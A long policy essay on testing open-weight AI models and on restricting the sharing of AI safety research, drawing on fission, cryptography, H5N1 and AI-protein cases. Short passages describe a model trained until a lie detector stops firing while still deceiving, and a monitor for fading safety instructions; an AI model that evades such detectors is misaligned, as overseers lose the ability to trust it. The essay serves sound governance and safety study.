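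By Seger and colleagues' reasoning, this is backwards, because the government reviews closed models, which their developers could withdraw, and skips open models, which nobody can recall. The exemption is easier to understand politically. A voluntary programme works on companies that want good relations with Washington, and a source told Axios that China "doesn't care about that". The administration also wants to encourage American open models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

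Mandatory testing would probably have to come from Congress. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a new law or an existing one to rely on. One candidate is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no exemption for open weights. The duties grow with the size of the developer:

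- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, before or at the time of deployment.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed outside verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time.

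Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This power would work better for closed models than for open ones. A developer could publish its risk report and its weights on the same day, and a suspension order issued the next day would not remove copies already downloaded. To protect people from a dangerous open model, the bill would need to make developers wait between publishing the report and releasing the weights.

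Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would require large developers to test their models for serious risks. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk similar in size to the one in the FRONTIER Act. Under either bill, a worrying test result by itself would not stop a release.

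Neither bill had become law by early December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

Other proposals concern where a model comes from. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee released a report comparing Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive parts of critical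 infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such rules might protect an agency from a model with hidden faults, but they would not stop an attacker who downloads the same model, which was Amodei's objection to a ban.

### Incumbents, foreign developers and self-assessment

Critics of mandatory testing suspect it would protect the leading companies. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The size limits in both bills partly address this concern, since a startup or university would be exempt from the most expensive duties.

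But a fair test could still favour closed developers. If open models must meet a stricter threshold, more of them will fail, and a company can keep selling access through an interface to a model that an open developer has to hold back. A shortage of assessors could make matters worse. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuse on X, warned that if only a few firms qualified and each had a long waiting list, the delay would work like a ban. This is speculation for now, and the FRONTIER Act would have government auditors report every year on the market for verifiers. The Manhattan Institute would instead use testing to get more open models. Under its plan, leading laboratories that agreed to regular, independently tested releases would receive antitrust protection so they could cooperate on security.

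American law has little hold over developers abroad, who make many of the strongest open models. According to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came within three points of the best closed American model on one widely used index, and Chinese models handle close to 60% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to AI models. American officials can download and test such a model themselves, but only once everyone else can download it too. If only American developers had to test models before release, attackers could use a Chinese model instead, and the rule would mostly delay American releases.

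Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would hurt it too. There are some signs of interest in China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Z.AI helped write a framework that would have it hold back its own dangerous models, and that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models. It also describes President Xi Jinping as encouraging open source without conditions, so it is too early to tell whether those rules will stop a release.

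Under a voluntary system, the developer also assesses its own model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed that release for extra tests in 2025, but it chose the standard and made the decision without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 has the same weakness, since Z.AI decided when the model was ready. The FRONTIER Act would bring in outside verifiers, but only for the largest developers, who would choose and presumably pay them.

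Özcan and colleagues want a shared standard with tiers, so that more capable models face stricter conditions before release. They suggest that for some high-stakes uses, developers might in future give the weights only to verified users, much as medical databases restrict who can see their records.

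## The case for sharing some research only within trusted groups

Supporters of restricted sharing are mainly concerned with ideas, such as a new explanation of how language models reason or remember. A developer can test a finished model before publishing its weights, but nobody can test an idea the same way. These supporters would still publish most safety research. They would share the rest only with people they trust not to use it to make AI more powerful, at least until they understood what it could lead to.

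### How safety research could strengthen models

To stop a model from deceiving people, researchers may need to understand in detail how it reasons, and that understanding could probably also help someone make it reason better. In 2023 the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways interpretability could advance AI capabilities. An attempt to make a model easier to understand might lead to a better design, or a finding might give someone else the idea for one. Interpretability tools could also speed up development, since a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer attempts to teach it.

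Hobbhahn and Chan knew of very few cases where interpretability had led to stronger models, but thought this might only mean that the methods didn't work well yet. They expected interpretability to help capabilities more as it became more useful for safety. One researcher they consulted thought that reliably detecting deception would take enough understanding to write a model roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. Developers had found current designs largely by guesswork, so anyone who understood them that well could probably improve them a lot.

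Publishing such a finding gives it to everyone at once, including the many machine-learning researchers who work on capabilities. Like published weights, it can't be taken back, because someone could remember the method even if every copy disappeared.

Another reason to keep some safety tools private is that developers could train models against them. If researchers publish a lie detector for models, a developer might train a model until the detector stops going off, but the model may only have learned to lie in a way the detector misses.

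### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on AI safety since about 2003, acted on this reasoning early. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

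MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start. Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why it was hard to know whether such work was safe to share. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so its discoverer could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, which can. MIRI didn't know which example its own discoveries would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

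MIRI also expected secrecy to help its researchers think. Some had noticed that they avoided certain lines of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether the results might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The only evidence for this was their own impressions, but the expected benefit explains why MIRI wanted secrecy from the start of a project and not just at publication.

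Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. Other researchers might also waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

Two years later, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the main project. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", and he was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still undisclosed. MIRI (2024) described scaling back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022. By 2024 it was working on governance papers and a book.

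Plenty of open research fails too, so secrecy may not have caused this failure. But it did prevent outsiders from looking for the mistake, reusing the parts that worked, or judging whether the ideas had ever been dangerous enough to justify hiding them.

### Conjecture's infohazard policy

Conjecture, a London company founded in March 2022, tried to write rules that other organisations could copy. Its chief executive was Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided not to release a replica of GPT-2. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers one kind of infohazard (information that could do harm by spreading), namely anything that might help others build powerful general-purpose AI sooner, such as code that trains networks faster. Conjecture also didn't want outsiders to know which published techniques interested it, because that could draw attention to them.

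Conjecture classed each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while private ones were open to whole groups, such as all of Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation. Leahy had access to everything. Before a team could publish private work, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. The company asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and would fire anyone who leaked on purpose, including executives.

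The company restricted access even among its own staff because secrets become harder to keep as more people know them. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, and people leak independently, the chance that none of 30 people leaks is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. With 95% reliability it falls to 21%, and with 90% to 4%. Even with 99% reliability, a network of 300 people has about a 5% chance of avoiding a leak.

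When Conjecture posted the policy online, one commenter warned that waiting for outside approval could turn days into months. The commenter also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss strategy with, since no one else would know about all the projects.

In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture reported that many people had praised its policy, but none of their organisations had publicly committed to a similar one, and it knew of only one organisation that had adopted such a policy privately. Conjecture had hoped that shared rules would let organisations talk to each other more freely. The company also decided to publish its harmless work faster and with less polish, because it had learned that interpretability researchers had many small unpublished experiments that others could use. According to Leahy's *2 Years* (2024), the company had turned to building controllable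 AI systems for businesses by February 2024.

### Soares's proposal for a wider network

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, suggested that researchers from different organisations form a network, share their findings freely inside it and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares still supported interpretability research and thought it much more urgent to stop people publishing work aimed directly at building stronger models.

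Soares thought interpretability researchers could keep publishing for the time being, because the field was probably not near any insight that would make models much more powerful, and secrecy would slow its growth. But Soares expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would produce serious capability gains along the way, and researchers would need to stop publishing before then.

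Researchers would find it hard to recognise when to close the network, because they would have to do it before the dangerous discovery, when they had the least evidence that it was necessary. They would also have to start keeping secrets after years of being rewarded for publishing.

### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan preferred to decide case by case how widely to share a finding, an approach they called differential publishing. They first noted that publication lets many people build on each other's safety work and helps new researchers get noticed. Under their approach, the researcher weighs how easily a finding could advance safety against how much it could advance capabilities. Findings with little potential to strengthen models should go to everyone, while those with a lot should go first to a few trusted people and organisations.

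As a rough guide, they ranked basic insights into how networks work as the riskiest, because these could change how developers design or train models. Methods for detecting what a model represents seemed safer, and further examples of a known mechanism safer still. They advised unsure researchers to ask someone more senior, and told beginners not to worry much about a first project.

The researcher also chooses how far a finding should travel:

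| Where the researcher shares it | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|
| A private document | A few colleagues chosen for their expertise and discretion, rarely newcomers |
| The forums LessWrong and AI Alignment Forum | Anyone, though an unusually large share of readers care about safety |
| A public preprint server | Academics, who rarely count blog posts as research |
| A major conference | A larger and more varied group of machine-learning researchers |

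The biggest step is from the first row to the second, since everything after the private document is public. A forum post can also reach many more people than its author expects. This happened to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, whose work on how networks suddenly learn general rules became widely known after a Twitter thread went viral.

Hobbhahn and Chan expected a small number of publication decisions to have most of the effect. Most papers change little, but a few change the whole field, such as the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone who has published five minor results without causing harm therefore has little reason to assume a major one will be safe. However, the benefits of research are also concentrated in a few papers, so wrongly withholding one could prevent a lot of good.

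Suppose a researcher finds that a language model loses track of its safety instructions in long conversations because later text gradually overwrites the pattern of internal activity that stores them. Developers could use this finding to build a monitor that warns when an instruction is fading. They could also redesign the model to protect the pattern, which would make it better at any long task, including a cyberattack.

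The researcher could start by sending a private document to a few colleagues, who would check whether other models forget in the same way and how much the new design helps. If it barely helps, the researcher can publish everything. If it helps a lot, publishing even the monitor alone would show a skilled engineer where to look, because the monitor's code has to read the pattern.

The value of waiting depends largely on how soon someone else will make the same discovery. If other groups are a few months behind, withholding the finding gains little time and leaves everyone without the monitor. Waiting gains more if they are years behind. The researcher could give the monitor privately to the companies with the most capable models, where it would be most useful, but those companies would also benefit most from the better design.

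Hobbhahn and Chan noted that improving models through understanding might be better than improving them through trial and error, because people would know more about how the new models work. They doubted this advantage would last, since developers would soon modify the design in ways that made it harder to understand.

### Choosing safer research

Nanda, one of several researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thought choosing what to study mattered more than deciding whether to publish. If publishing a result would do harm, Nanda thought, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Nanda wanted interpretability to become a large field that valued understanding models over improving their scores, and thought that trying to predict every indirect effect would paralyse people. Nanda still thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone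 working on capabilities without helping people understand models.

Choosing projects carefully would prevent many difficult publishing decisions, but it would help less with unexpected discoveries. Nanda acknowledged that it can be hard to tell in advance which research will turn out to be harmful. If a few unexpected discoveries carry most of the risk, researchers still need a plan for handling them.

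The culture Nanda hoped for isn't guaranteed either. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a Stanford researcher, argues that the field should look for methods that lead from analysis to better models, and people who share that goal would see a capability gain as a success.

Stephen Casper of MIT argued that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all, because others may copy or misuse it. He also argued that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the results. MIRI took almost the opposite approach, encouraging researchers to have the idea first and consider the danger later. Casper's advice doesn't rely on secrets staying secret, but it can rule out work that could also prevent serious harm. In the example of the fading instructions, the researcher would have had to give up the monitor to avoid discovering the better design.

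Casper also doubted that interpretability deserved special suspicion. Many methods that make a model easier to understand also make it perform worse, which is a reason to publish them. Casper thought people should ask the same questions about other safety research. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, had already influenced commercial AI far more than interpretability had.

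### Tools that improve through use

The pseudonymous commenter 1a3orn, replying to Soares, argued that people underestimate the drawbacks of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a search for one great insight, which a small group might find in private. But interpretability also produces software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. PyTorch, a popular open-source toolkit for building neural networks, improved this way.

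1a3orn accepted that good public tools for looking inside AI models would probably also speed up capabilities. But 1a3orn would still prefer that everyone have these tools, even if AI were six months further ahead after five years as a result.

This argument is strongest for tools that many people need to run on many different models, and Hobbhahn and Chan's approach would usually allow researchers to publish those tools. It is weaker for a rare insight that a few people could develop without much outside help. 1a3orn conceded that the field probably involves both, and wasn't certain which described it better.

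Researchers at competing organisations have continued to cooperate in public. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose authors include Nanda, Casper, and staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists unsolved problems in the field. However, publishing open problems reveals less than publishing their solutions would.

### Admitting members and keeping promises

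A trusted network would first have to decide whether to admit people who work for the leading AI companies. Those companies employ many interpretability researchers and control the models that most need checking, so a network that excluded their staff would lose much of its expertise. But staff who joined would have to keep useful ideas from colleagues whose job is to build a better model. The people with the most to contribute would therefore find the promise in Soares's proposal hardest to keep.

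Enforcement would also be harder between organisations than within one. Conjecture could fire an employee who leaked, but with other organisations it relied mostly on reputation, which it thought would work because the field was small. However, reputation only deters people who expect to get caught, and outsiders might never notice if a company used a secret idea to train its next model. The company could also say that its own staff had thought of the idea independently. A contract would allow the network to sue, but the network would still need proof.

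Researchers outside the main organisations may also not know anyone they can safely ask. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, the pseudonymous writer porby (2022) imagined an independent researcher who finds a way to make models learn much faster but has no trusted contacts. The discovery might help someone working on safety, but telling the wrong person could be disastrous.

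porby proposed a shared online hub where anyone could submit work but only approved people could read it, with tighter restrictions on more sensitive material. Since most contributors couldn't see what others had submitted, some readers would have to monitor the hub and put people with related work in touch. porby asked about a dozen people in the field and found "zero enthusiastic takers" for that job. porby also came to expect that large organisations would share nothing there that they wouldn't publish openly. The people best qualified to run the hub were busy with their own research, and it didn't solve a problem that any of them had.

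*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests gathering the best researchers in one organisation that shares its work internally but not with anyone else. Its author thought MIRI had failed to fill this role. Such an organisation would make sharing easier for the researchers it hired, but it would exclude other independent researchers.

*Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?* (2023) suggests that a safety laboratory, or several together, could admit independent researchers who accepted confidentiality, limits on working for competitors and restrictions on publishing. These researchers could learn what the laboratories knew, but they might have little public work to show when applying for jobs or grants.

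## What physics, cryptography and biology learned from withholding research

Physicists, cryptographers and biologists all tried to keep dangerous findings within trusted groups long before anyone proposed it for AI, with mixed results. Physicists failed to agree on secrecy in 1939, but those in the United States agreed to it a year later. Cryptographers kept publishing despite pressure from an intelligence agency. In biology, an American advisory board asked two journals to censor papers on bird flu, then changed its mind, partly because nobody could make the plan work.

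### Szilard's appeal in 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he realised that if an atom hit by one neutron released two, those could hit other atoms and start a chain reaction, which might power factories or a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists weren't interested. They thought the reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions Szilard had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

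The danger became more real in January 1939, when physicists learned that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Szilard, who had moved to New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

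On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed with no cable, the French assumed Szilard had given up. In March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. At about the same time, the Columbia physicists asked *Physical Review* to hold back papers reporting the same discovery.

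One important number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group working on fission soon supported the idea. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it would work.

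The French refused, replying that the American press had already heard about related work in Washington, although that work concerned a harmless side effect of fission. Joliot also believed in open science, and his group needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. The French doubted that every laboratory would keep to the plan, which, as far as they knew, had only two refugees behind it. Even if every laboratory did, they thought copies of the papers would probably reach Germany. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, Joliot apparently refused because of a letter sent to *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both accounts, an early disclosure undermined French trust in the plan.

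On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Weart concluded that the French paper had set off official research programmes in both countries.

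When groups decide separately whether to publish, the one most willing to publish decides for everyone. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) warns of a similar problem in AI, known as the unilateralist's curse. Even if 90% of developers are very careful, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to deploy powerful models.

### Self-censorship in American journals

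American physicists succeeded the following year, with almost no help from their government. Szilard had asked an official uranium committee to act on secrecy. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet established their reputations. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis.

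This piecemeal approach left gaps. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay publication. But in June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process, because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission.

Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a more systematic scheme. Breit asked journal editors to send him possibly sensitive papers on fission, circulated them to a small committee, and told the editors whether to publish. Everyone took part voluntarily. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would still get credit.

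The scheme was still nominally in force in June 1945, although there was almost nothing left to review after most physicists joined the war effort. It began in much better conditions than the 1939 plan. Germany was defeating France, and physicists who had disliked secrecy changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Breit also needed agreement from only one country, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out.

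### Whether secrecy misled the German programme

The strongest claim for the value of this secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the figure, but a senior colleague eventually asked him to keep it secret. German physicists later decided that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, gave up on graphite and never got enough heavy water. Weart thought publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

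*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) uses wartime reports to reconstruct what the Germans knew. In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested what was probably the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. He calculated that carbon itself had an absorption of 7.5 millibarns, a unit for how readily atoms capture neutrons. A colleague had put the limit for a working reactor at 7.8, which left almost no margin. Bothe didn't realise that the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Wilhelm Hanle found the boron a few months later. By February 1942 the German army knew about the impurity, but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

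The Americans had come close to ruling out graphite as well. Fermi's low figure almost certainly came from experimental error, and a repeat in 1942 gave a higher one. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could take over a large manufacturer's production. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and badly needed other coke for steel. German graphite had more than four times the boron-equivalent impurity of the graphite the Americans developed for Fermi's reactor.

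This suggests the secret measurement mattered less than Weart thought. Publishing it might have led German physicists to suspect their graphite sooner, perhaps while they still had time to look for something purer, but it would not have given them the coke. Withholding knowledge achieves less when an adversary also lacks the materials to use it.

### The NSA and public-key cryptography

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography. Older codes required two people to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The technique now protects online banking and shopping.

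The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, considered public-key cryptography classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had invented it without access to secrets. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, had already invented it. *Non-Secret Encryption* (Bomgardner) reports that three GCHQ staff developed the main methods in the early 1970s and that the agency didn't reveal this until 1997. One of the three, James Ellis, died a month before the announcement. British secrecy delayed the public's access by only about three years, but it denied the inventors public recognition for more than two decades.

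In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the engineering institute that had published Hellman's papers, warning that such articles might break the law on arms exports. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency had prompted the letter. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) describes how Hellman still spoke at a conference that October and presented two students' papers for them. Stanford's lawyer had advised that a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor.

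The government tried other kinds of control. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, not to disclose an encryption device to anyone except federal agents, or face a fine and two years in prison. After protests, it withdrew the order within months. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes a 1978 Justice Department memo, which concluded that using the arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing was unconstitutional. Inman sought a law like the one on atomic secrets, but it had no chance in Congress.

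The NSA also reviewed applications for research grants, which gave it a chance to stop work before there was anything to publish, but only if its reviewers could recognise a threat from a proposal. They approved a grant to Ron Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, now one of the most important public-key systems. According to an internal NSA history, Rivest's proposal was too general for the agency to spot the danger.

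### Voluntary review and the success of open research

In 1980 a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and administrators, together with the NSA's general counsel, looked for a compromise. Under the scheme described in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It could suggest changes, cuts or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as possible. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. No author had to take part or follow the advice. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

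By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two, and settled both cases with the people involved. Pierce called the scheme a failure that researchers had largely ignored, but that is hard to reconcile with 46 submissions from a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA did recognise the scheme's obvious weakness, which was that someone with a major breakthrough could publish it without submitting it for review.

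The scheme lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", as Inman put it, because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Wallerstein had warned that it might not suit other fields. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, most of them knew each other, and the NSA had the expertise to judge their papers.

The NSA was also trying to contain an idea that was already popular. When the inventors of RSA offered copies of their report by post, 7,000 people asked for one. Businesses needed encryption to protect their computers, and the government wasn't going to provide it. Free-speech law and a sympathetic press made academics even harder to silence.

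Inman later said the harm had been smaller than he feared, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption at first. He had come to think the NSA should have been more interested in how quickly companies could get it. Outsiders can't check how much intelligence the agency lost, but Inman was in a good position to know and was admitting that he had overestimated the harm.

The NSA had more success with technical standards. It wanted IBM to shorten the key in a new national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight left an attacker with 1/256 as many to try. Banks and other businesses used the weakened standard for years. Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with it, but documents released later contradicted him, which hurt trust between the agency and researchers.

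### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both with US government funding. Their results might help scientists develop vaccines or watch for dangerous mutations in birds, but could also help someone make a biological weapon.

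The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should remove the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that certain authorised researchers were to get the full versions. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission because of possible misuse. By the time the board voted, other laboratories already knew that such a virus was possible, because Fouchier had announced the main result at a conference in September.

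In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how they extended the pause for months while governments considered new rules. Three leading researchers then argued that some countries had met the conditions for restarting and others were close. The group ended the pause a year after it began.

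The plan to censor the papers collapsed much sooner. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government asked the board to review revised manuscripts, and this time the board recommended publishing them in full. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) reports that the board had decided the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, said that the board also "couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency wanted the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that May.

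The board had also lowered its estimate of the danger, so the case doesn't show whether redaction would have survived for a more alarming paper. It shows a problem with timing more clearly, since the board promised to share details with trusted people before anyone had worked out who would choose them or how they would receive the files.

### American policy on dangerous biology in 2026

The US government now relies more on refusing to fund dangerous experiments. It had planned to introduce new oversight rules on 6 May 2025, but the White House ordered a replacement the day before. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* gives the deadline as 120 days. The White House science office approved the new policy more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for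 Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The US government's policy on high-risk life sciences research bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. It also restricts some international research, and officials will judge projects by their possible consequences instead of relying on a short list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). Review and reporting will be stricter for all life sciences research, with independent assessments of some projects (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). A group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology, but the policy doesn't ban it (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

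The new gain-of-function policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Some specialists told Infection Control Today that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026). Stopping an experiment avoids having to hide its results, a point Stephen Casper made about risky AI research. But reviewers must then predict what a project will find, and the NSA's reviewers failed to do that with Rivest's grant.

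### Sharing protein-design data in tiers

In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers achieved what the H5N1 board could not. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous genes, such as those for toxins, with software that looks for similarities to known sequences. The team used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins so that they might still work but their sequences looked unfamiliar. The screening software missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

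The researchers privately told the makers of the screening software about the weakness, and the makers improved the software before the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The new versions catch most, but not all, of the redesigned proteins that are likely to work. The paper explains the weakness and the fix, but a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, controls access to the sensitive data and code. Applicants say who they are and why they need the material, and the more hazardous files have stricter conditions.

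The team had advantages over the flu researchers because the defence was a software update and only a few organisations had to install it before publication. The AI design tools are publicly available, so a skilled attacker could probably repeat the work. The data tiers therefore mainly keep ready-made material from people who couldn't produce it themselves.

| | Fission, 1939–1940 | Public-key cryptography | H5N1 flu | AI-designed proteins |
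|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few laboratories in several countries | A few dozen academics, later many more | Two teams and two journals | One team and a few software makers |
| Ease of rediscovery | High: two groups found the neutrons at about the same time | High: academics matched GCHQ's secret work in about three years | High for experts: two teams succeeded at about the same time | High for experts, who can use public tools |
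| Speed of defence | No adequate defence | Immediate, since people could use the new codes to protect themselves | Slow, since vaccines take time | Months, through software updates |
| Who decided | Physicists and journal editors | Authors, with advice from the NSA | Journals, with advice from a federal board | Authors and the journal, with a non-profit controlling access |
| Outcome | Failed internationally, then worked within the United States | Open research prevailed | Full publication after a delay | Open paper, restricted data |

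### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to explain these differences. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, when AI researchers were taking most of their arguments from computer security, and wanted those researchers to learn from other fields too. They consider only whether publishing a finding helps attackers more than defenders. A finding that helps attackers more could still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

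Attackers gain little from a paper if they could have made the discovery themselves, or if they can't understand or use it. Publication is most useful to those between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. An original insight helps skilled teams that couldn't quite have reached it alone. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write their own from the paper. Model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

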